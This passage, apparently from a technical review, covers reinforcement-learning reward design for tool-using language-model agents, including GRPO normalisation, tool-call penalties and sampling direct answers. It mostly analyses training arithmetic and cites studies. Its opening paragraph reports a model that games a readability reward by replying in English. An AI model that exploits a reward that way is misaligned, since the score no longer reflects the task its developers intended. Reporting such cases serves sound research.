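Some researchers count this loss of scale as an advantage. In *MO-GRPO*, which appeared some months before *GDPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed normalising each reward separately. They prove that stretching or shifting any one reward leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged, so developers don't have to tune the scales. In their translation experiment, one reward measured accuracy and the other measured how easy the Japanese was to read, and readability varied more. Under GRPO, a Llama model asked for readable Japanese eventually replied in English, which scored 0.99 for readability. With separate normalisation it translated properly, and an outside judge preferred its translations to those of the untrained model 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 35.6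 per cent for GRPO.

The scores for readability and translation accuracy have no natural common unit, so scaling them separately loses no meaningful exchange rate. Tool calls, however, have a price. If a search provider halves its fee, the developer can halve $\lambda$ in a summed reward. Under separate scaling, halving $\lambda$ has no effect, and the developer has to find a new loss weight by experiment. *Continual Tool-Space Extension Learning for Multimodal Agents* (2026), which adopts HDPO for agents that keep acquiring new tools, also has a separate weight for efficiency.

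Hu and colleagues suggest a compromise that divides the summed, centred reward by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between the rewards, including each varying reward's correlation of 1 with itself. Correlations don't depend on units, so in an all-correct group where only the tool penalty varies, the divisor is 1 and a penalty of 0.01 keeps its original scale. On the four coding benchmarks, this method beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points on average, though none of the rewards there penalised tool use.

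The method has its own weakness when applied to tool penalties. Suppose that in a group every trajectory with a tool call succeeds and every trajectory without one fails. Accuracy and the tool penalty then have a correlation of −1, so the correlations sum to zero. Only the tiny safety constant remains in the denominator, and the advantages become enormous unless the training code limits them. A fixed divisor would avoid this and still preserve the size of the tool penalty, provided that the penalty applies only to correct trajectories.

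Any penalty for tool calls that the developer trains into the agent also stays fixed when circumstances change. *CARE-PO* therefore lets the operator choose at deployment between higher accuracy and fewer calls. On four multi-hop benchmarks, the setting for fewer calls made roughly a quarter to a half as many. The success rate held steady or rose for models with 4 and 27 billion parameters but fell for one with 9 billion.

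## When every sampled trajectory uses a tool

A penalty on tool calls affects training only through differences between the attempts in a group. If every attempt uses a tool, the group provides no evidence of the reward for answering directly, and changing the baseline or divisor can't supply it. This situation is realistic, since Yan and colleagues' agent used tools 98 per cent of the time when they trained it with ordinary GRPO.

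### What the group can still teach

Suppose a developer subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of any attempt that uses a tool, for example to account for starting a sandbox in which to run code. If all eight attempts in a group use a tool, every reward and the group mean fall by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. The agent would learn the same thing from this group if the penalty were zero or larger than the reward for a correct answer.

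When every attempt in a group uses a tool, subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the charge for the first call, but not the charges for later calls. Suppose four correct attempts make 1, 2, 3 and 6 calls, with a charge of 0.05 per call. Their centred advantages are +0.10, +0.05, 0 and −0.15. Making the first call free would give the same advantages, because every attempt makes a first call. The agent therefore learns to make one call instead of six, but it doesn't learn to make none. If a fifth correct attempt makes no calls, it gets the highest advantage in the group, +0.12.

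The agent can still learn from the other differences between the attempts, such as which tool it chose, what it asked for and how it used the result. If the attempts that read a label with text recognition succeed and those that crop the image fail, the update favours text recognition.

The rate of tool use can still change indirectly. All tasks share the same parameters, so training on tasks where the agent sometimes answers directly can change how often it uses tools on the others. Dividing the loss by trajectory length can also change the rate, just as it can change the probability of a shared first search query, but this effect does not depend on whether the tool was useful.

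### The odds of sampling a direct answer

If the agent uses a tool with probability $p$, independently in each attempt, it uses a tool in all $G$ attempts of a group with probability $p^G$.

| Tool rate | No tool-free trajectory, groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 | Gradient on the decision, relative to a 50% tool rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 100% |
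| 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | 36% |
| 98% | 85% | 72% | 27% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 0.4% |

The last column comes from the same simple model as the Stratified GRPO example, in which the agent's only parameter, $\theta$, is the log-odds of using a tool. Let $\mu_T$ be the average reward with tools and $\mu_D$ the average reward for answering directly. Neither depends on $\theta$, so only the between-type part of the gradient remains. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, which gives

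$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p)\,(\mu_T-\mu_D).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a tool rate of 50 per cent and 0.0196 at 98 per cent. At the higher rate, the agent changes its tool use slowly even if direct answers are much better.

Because this is the true gradient of the expected reward, every on-policy method that estimates it correctly produces the same average update, whether it uses raw rewards, a stored baseline, a value model or the mean of the other attempts. GRPO's centring only multiplies that average by $(G-1)/G$. Dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge the update from a group that contains a tool-free trajectory, but in the other 85 per cent of groups there is nothing to enlarge.

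A strong habit is therefore disproportionately hard to unlearn. Suppose direct answers are better by a fixed amount and training takes plain gradient steps with a fixed learning rate. Compared with starting from 90 per cent, lowering the tool-use rate to 50 per cent takes about four times as many updates from 98 per cent and about 76 times as many from 99.9 per cent.

### Raw rewards on a group of failures

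Restoring the reward level would give a learning signal to an agent that always uses tools and always fails, but that signal can lower its tool rate even when answering directly would also fail. Suppose all eight attempts at such a task use a tool and receive a reward of −1. GRPO makes no update. With raw rewards, the simple model above does update. The gradient of a tool-using attempt's log-probability has a component of $1-p=0.02$ along $\theta$, so the average policy gradient along $\theta$ is −0.02, which lowers the tool rate.

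The table shows the average push on the log-odds of tool use for every kind of group that can occur on this task, at a tool rate of 98 per cent.

| Attempts in the group, all failing | Share of groups | Push from raw rewards | Push from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with tools | 85% | −0.020 | 0 |
| Seven with tools, one direct | 14% | +0.105 | 0 |
| Six or fewer with tools | 1% | +0.230 or more | 0 |
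| Average over all groups | | 0 | 0 |

Neither way of answering is better, so the average update should be zero, and it is with both methods. With raw rewards, however, the agent repeatedly drifts away from tools and is pushed back. About 5.7 groups without a direct answer come between one group that has one and the next. Together they lower the log-odds of using a tool by 0.114, and the next group with a direct answer raises them by 0.114 on average.

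The push from the all-tool group would have been the same if direct answers always succeeded, because it depends only on the reward that the tool-using attempts received. It therefore depends on where the developer set zero on the reward scale. If failure earns 0, a group of failures produces a raw push of zero. A group of eight successes that each earn 1 produces a push of +0.02, which strengthens tool use even on a question that the agent could have answered directly.

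Negative raw rewards are useful in that they make a failing habit less common, so the agent tries other things sooner. But this is a form of exploration, and it discourages tools just as much on tasks where tools are the better choice and the agent hasn't yet learned to use them. The agent still has to sample direct answers to get evidence in favour of them.

### Rising tool calls in mathematics

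Some agents call tools more often as training goes on. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The models first imitated demonstrations, then trained with DAPO using a reward for correct answers only and a limit of 16 calls. On competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, the seven-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8.

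To judge whether this was too many, Zeng and colleagues estimated an upper limit on reasonable tool use, which they call tool@1024. It is the average, over problems, of the largest number of calls that a model needed to reach a correct answer, measured after the demonstrations and before reinforcement learning. All the trained models ended up above this limit. But the limit covers only problems that the earlier model could solve. Training raised the seven-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 10 to 40 per cent, and the newly solved problems may need more calls.

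The absence of tool-free trajectories probably didn't cause this rise. It could keep an agent from dropping to zero calls, but it doesn't push an agent from two calls to seven. A group whose attempts make 2, 5 and 8 calls contains all the evidence needed to choose between those numbers. Zeng and colleagues give a simpler explanation in their theoretical section. If calls carry no penalty, a call is worth making whenever it raises the chance of success, even by a hundredth of a percentage point.

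Their second experiment supports this explanation. They continued training with groups of 32 and subtracted 0.05 from the reward for a correct answer for each tool call. The table compares the seven-billion-parameter model trained with and without this penalty. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | Accuracy without charge | Calls without charge | Accuracy with charge | Calls with charge |
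|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3% | 2.2 | 92.4% | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 4.5 | 35.8% | 2.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 8.6 | 24.2% | 2.5 |

An average of 0.3 calls on GSM8K means that the model answered at least 70 per cent of the time without calling a tool. It must therefore have sampled direct answers during training and received higher rewards for them. This is not surprising with groups of 32, since even if 98 per cent of attempts used a tool, 48 per cent of groups would still contain at least one direct answer. The experiment shows that penalising tool calls works when groups include both tool-using and tool-free attempts. It can't show how much a lack of such groups had contributed to the model's earlier tool use, because Zeng and colleagues don't report how many attempts in each group were tool-free.

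Another result is hard to reconcile with the table above, in which the model averages 1.7 tool calls with the penalty. In a test of different group sizes and sampling temperatures, described as part of the same penalised method, it averaged 4.7 to 5.1 calls over the three benchmarks, close to the 5.1 it averaged without the penalty.

Zeng and colleagues also show that many models call tools on questions they could answer alone. On GSM8K questions that a model got right at least half the time without tools, models made 0.93 calls on average, and having the tool lowered their accuracy by 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model family. Part of that drop is probably an artefact, because the study seems to have used the same eight tool-free answers both to select the easy questions and to measure baseline accuracy, so lucky answers inflate the baseline. Models trained by reinforcement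 learning averaged 1.42 calls, against 0.86 for ordinary open models, but the four trained models ranged from 0.21 to 3.09, so rewarding only correct answers doesn't always lead to heavy tool use.

### Helpful and harmful calls in crop-and-zoom training

To tell whether a tool call was necessary, we need to know what would have happened without it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues measured this outside the training groups in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026). They used GRPO with groups of eight and a reward of 0 or 1 to train two vision models that can crop an image and enlarge the result. Every 80 gradient steps, they tested each model on six benchmarks, both with and without the tool.

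Comparing the model's answers to each question with and without the tool available separates the tool's gains from its harms. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without the tool. With the tool available, it corrects 10 wrong answers after calling the tool and 2 without calling it. It also loses 5 correct answers after a call and 1 without a call. The net effect is 10 + 2 − 5 − 1, or 6 more correct answers. The final score of 66 would not show the five harmful calls.

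Ma and colleagues found that the harms from tool calls shrank steadily during training, while the gains soon levelled off in one model and declined in the other. For Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with this tool, they attribute 70 per cent of the total change in accuracy to better tool-free performance. For Qwen3-VL, which had earlier training with it, the figure is 78 per cent. Training without access to the tool produced nearly the same final tool-free accuracy as training with it, 64.4 per cent against 63.6 for Qwen2.5-VL and 67.8 against 68.1 for Qwen3-VL.

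Harms may be shrinking partly because the model answers more consistently. Each measurement uses one answer per question and condition, so the answer to a borderline question can change from right to wrong just because the prompt changed, and the method counts that as a harm. As a model becomes more reliable, such reversals become rarer in both directions, so gains and harms both fall. The gains seem mostly genuine, at least for Qwen3-VL. Two human judges and a language model agreed that the crop had helped in 93 per cent of Qwen3-VL's 187 gains from tool calls, but in only 63 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's 82.

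None of this isolates the effect of missing tool-free trajectories. Ma and colleagues didn't record how many attempts in each training group used the tool, and the falling harm suggests that the models learned to make better calls or fewer of them. The clearest error the researchers found was too little tool use. Qwen2.5-VL failed some questions without the tool both before and after training. Across three benchmarks, it still got 370 of these wrong when the tool was available, and in 271 of those cases it hadn't called the tool. Two of the researchers examined 100 of the 271 and judged that the model should have called it in 82.

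In a variant with a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool, Qwen2.5-VL called the tool more often, both on questions it could answer alone and on those it couldn't. Both the gains and the harms from tool use increased. The bonus is the same whether or not the call was necessary, so it affects how often the agent uses the tool more than when it uses it.

### Agents that stop calling tools

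The same arithmetic applies when tool use is rare. At a tool rate of 2 per cent, 85 per cent of groups of eight contain no attempt with a tool, and the gradient towards using tools is again 8 per cent of its value when half of attempts use one. *ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. It trained an eight-billion-parameter vision model that writes code to call tools for reading text, finding objects, counting and measuring depth. When only the outcome was rewarded, the total reward kept rising while the number of tool calls fell to zero.

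Mao and colleagues explain that a tool call can go wrong in several ways, such as when the code fails or the tool returns something useless. Attempts with tools therefore probably earned less on average than direct answers early in training. The sample still included both kinds, so the group comparison was working correctly when it reduced tool use. Later, calls become so rare that a group may have no attempts with tools to compare with direct answers. The agent can then get stuck without tools, just as a search agent can get stuck on one search. The results table doesn't include this agent, so it isn't clear how much accuracy it lost by giving up tools.

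A second example is weaker than it first appears. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO to zoom, rotate, flip and draw on images. They write that training on accuracy alone almost never leads to tool calls, but they also report an average of about one call per question. That average could mean that half the attempts make two calls and half make none, which would give plenty of comparisons between tool use and direct answers, or that every attempt makes exactly one call, which would leave no direct answers in any group. A developer has to log the share of attempts without any call to see which comparison is missing.

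ToolsRL trains the agent in two stages. The first rewards only tool calls, using known answers such as the box around an object or the rotation that sets a page upright. The second rewards only correct answers and their format. Tool use is optional and unrewarded in this second stage, but the agent still made 3 to 5 calls per question. ToolsRL scored 77.3 on rotated and flipped documents, compared with 62.6 for training on answers alone, and 71.0 on shrunken infographics, compared with 60.2. On several other benchmarks, the two methods scored within about a point of each other.

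These gains show that the tools helped on some tasks, but the agent may also have kept using them where they didn't. The test transformed each document image with a probability of 0.7, so about 30 per cent were already upright. Yet Dong and colleagues report that the agent combined several kinds of tool in 98.9 per cent of document cases, and nearly all its calls were zooms, rotations and flips. If that is a share of all answers, the agent combined tools on at least 96 per cent of the upright images. At this rate of tool use, 84 per cent of groups of 16 would contain no direct answer, so training on accuracy could do little to reduce unnecessary tool use.

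The design of the first stage may have contributed. When Dong and colleagues included upright documents, the agent learned to leave every document as it was, because questions about upright ones were easier to answer. They therefore removed the upright documents, which in this ablation raised accuracy on rotated documents from 67.1 to 79.4 per cent and cut calls from 7.0 to 4.3 per question. But the agent then never practised leaving a page alone in that stage. The second stage would have to teach this, and it can do so only if the agent still samples direct answers.

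### Measuring success without tools beforehand

One remedy is to measure how well the model answers without tools before reinforcement learning starts, and to build the result into the reward. Mao and colleagues had their model answer each question 16 times with the tools switched off. If it was right eight times or fewer, they gave it eight more attempts with the tools available but optional. They then sorted the questions into three groups.

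| Group | Correct without tools, out of 16 | Correct in the eight optional-tool attempts | Questions | Bonus for a correct answer with a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0–8 | At least 2 with a call, at most 1 without | 8,460 | 0.5 |
| Weak | 0–8 | Exactly 1 with a call | 6,481 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary | 9–15 | Not measured | 9,980 | 0 |

The measurement took 518,264 attempts for the 24,921 questions that were kept, of which 398,736 were without tools and 119,528 with optional tools. The whole reinforcement-learning run, including some steps after the reported version, used 198,656 attempts. The measurement therefore took at least 2.6 times as many attempts as the training, and more if the discarded questions are included. However, attempts without tools use less compute, and the same labels can serve several training runs from the same starting model.

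The labels can still be wrong in a way that brings back the original problem. The rule counts correct direct answers in the second stage only if the agent chose to answer directly. Suppose the model gets a question right 40 per cent of the time and tools make no difference. If it always calls a tool when one is available, the second stage contains no direct answers, and the rule labels the question "strong" 77 per cent of the time. If it calls a tool in 40 per cent of attempts, the rule applies that label 16 per cent of the time. Mao and colleagues argue that a model that knows the answer will simply give it, because nothing has rewarded tool use yet. That may be true of their model, but it wouldn't be true of one with a strong habit of calling tools. Comparing the success rate in the second stage with the rate over the first 16 attempts would avoid the problem without further sampling.

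The bonus also corrects too little tool use better than too much. If all eight attempts at an ordinary question use a tool and succeed, they get equal rewards and the advantages are zero. The penalty of 0.05 per call starts only at the seventh call, so training doesn't discourage an agent from making one needless call on every ordinary question. If the training code also divides by the group's standard deviation, bonuses of 0.5 and 0.2 have the same effect in a group where every answer is correct. In that case, the distinction between strong and weak questions matters only in groups with failures.

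The labels seem to have helped a great deal in the experiments. On HRBench-4K, the model scored 74.3 before reinforcement learning, 76.0 after training with a bonus of 0.2 on every question, and 81.4 after training with the labelled bonuses. On a set of Chinese real-world images, the three scores were 54.4, 50.6 and 68.7. The uniform bonus left the model worse than it started on the second test. That is a surprisingly large effect for a bonus of 0.2, and it suggests that something else may have gone wrong in that run. A run with the same bonuses assigned to questions at random would show how much the labels contribute.

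Before training, Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers on the GSM8K training set and paired correct answers that made few tool calls with answers that made many calls on the same question. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other without sampling new groups. A 32-billion-parameter model went from 2.5 calls to 0.5 on GSM8K, and its accuracy rose from 87.3 to 94.2 per cent.

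The preferred answers made either no tool calls or one. Only the pairs with a call-free answer compare using tools with not using them. The others lack that comparison, as do reward-model training pairs in which both answers use tools. Training took about six hours, but sampling probably used more compute. If 1,024 is the number of answers per question, the 7,500 training questions required about 7.7 million answers.

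### Answers before and after a call

A developer can estimate what a single tool call contributed by asking for an answer just before the call and another just after it, rather than comparing whole attempts. Mao and colleagues did this when preparing their demonstrations. A strong model proposed tool calls, and after each one a committee of eight models tried to answer the question from the evidence collected so far. The value of the call was the rise in the committee's average score. The search abandoned an approach as soon as the score fell, or when two calls in a row brought no improvement. It continued after a single call without improvement because some calls only prepare the next one, such as a crop that is still too small to read.

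For the first call, this directly compares using a tool with using none, since the committee also answers from the original image. It needs a lot of computation, as one question can require up to 22 tool calls and 184 committee answers over six rounds, with at most two proposals from each position and two positions kept after each round. Weak models on the committee help keep the estimate relevant to a small learner, but the committee's average isn't the learner's own success rate.

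A model trained on these demonstrations scored 74.3 on HRBench-4K, while one trained on a strong model's ordinary successful attempts scored 65.9. On three tests with large images, the first model cropped the image on 35 to 41 per cent of questions and the second on 54 to 74 per cent. The two sets of demonstrations also differed in other ways. For instance, the first included direct answers to questions the untrained model could already solve, so the results can't be attributed to the committee alone.

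The training code could make a similar comparison during reinforcement learning by interrupting each attempt before its first tool call, having the agent answer at once, and then letting the original attempt continue. A group of eight attempts would yield eight answers with tools and eight without, and would require eight extra short completions. The interrupted answers would probably understate what the agent can do alone, because it had been preparing a tool call rather than working towards an answer.

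### Reserving attempts for direct answers

The most direct remedy is to make sure that every group contains both kinds of attempt. Some hybrid reasoning models already train this way, with a fixed number of answers in each mode. Suppose the training code reserves a share $f$ of each group for direct answers and has the other attempts use a tool. Write $\Delta=\mu_T-\mu_D$ for the advantage of using tools. The group mean is then $\mu_T-f\Delta$ on average, so the average centred advantage is $f\Delta$ for an attempt with tools and $-(1-f)\Delta$ for a direct answer. Multiplying these by the components of $u$ along $\theta$, which are $1-p$ and $-p$, gives the average push on the log-odds of tool use:

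$$(1-f)\,f\Delta\,(1-p)+f\,(1-f)\Delta\,p=f(1-f)\,\Delta .$$

The push now depends on how many attempts the developer reserves. It no longer depends on the tool rate $p$, so how often the agent would have answered directly on its own has no effect.

| Group of eight | Average push | Compared with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, 98% tool rate | 0.017 Δ | 1 |
| One direct answer reserved | 0.109 Δ | 6.4 times |
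| Two reserved | 0.188 Δ | 10.9 times |
| Four reserved | 0.250 Δ | 14.6 times |

Sampling attempts from a rule other than the agent's own probabilities avoids the limit on on-policy methods. The usual off-policy correction would weight each attempt by its probability under the agent divided by its probability under the new sampling rule, but this would bring back the factor $p(1-p)$ and most of the slowness. Without the correction, the update for each task still has the right direction, but tasks on which the agent almost always makes the same choice get more weight than the average reward would give them.

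The downside is modest when direct answers are short. Reserving two of eight attempts for direct answers leaves six for learning how to use the tool, and the two direct answers are faster than the attempts they replace. The reserved attempts are mostly wasted on questions that nobody could answer without looking something up, so it would make sense to reserve them on only some tasks or to stop once direct answers have failed often enough. One direct answer per group is also weak evidence about a single question because it may be a lucky guess, but such errors average out over many questions.

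How the training code obtains direct answers also matters. Ma and colleagues found that describing the crop tool in the prompt but blocking its use gave lower accuracy than not mentioning the tool, by 5.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points for Qwen3-VL. Direct answers sampled this way would make tools look more valuable than they are. Removing the description avoids this but trains the agent on a different prompt from the one used in deployment. Keeping the normal prompt and supplying the first few words of a direct answer would keep training closer to deployment.
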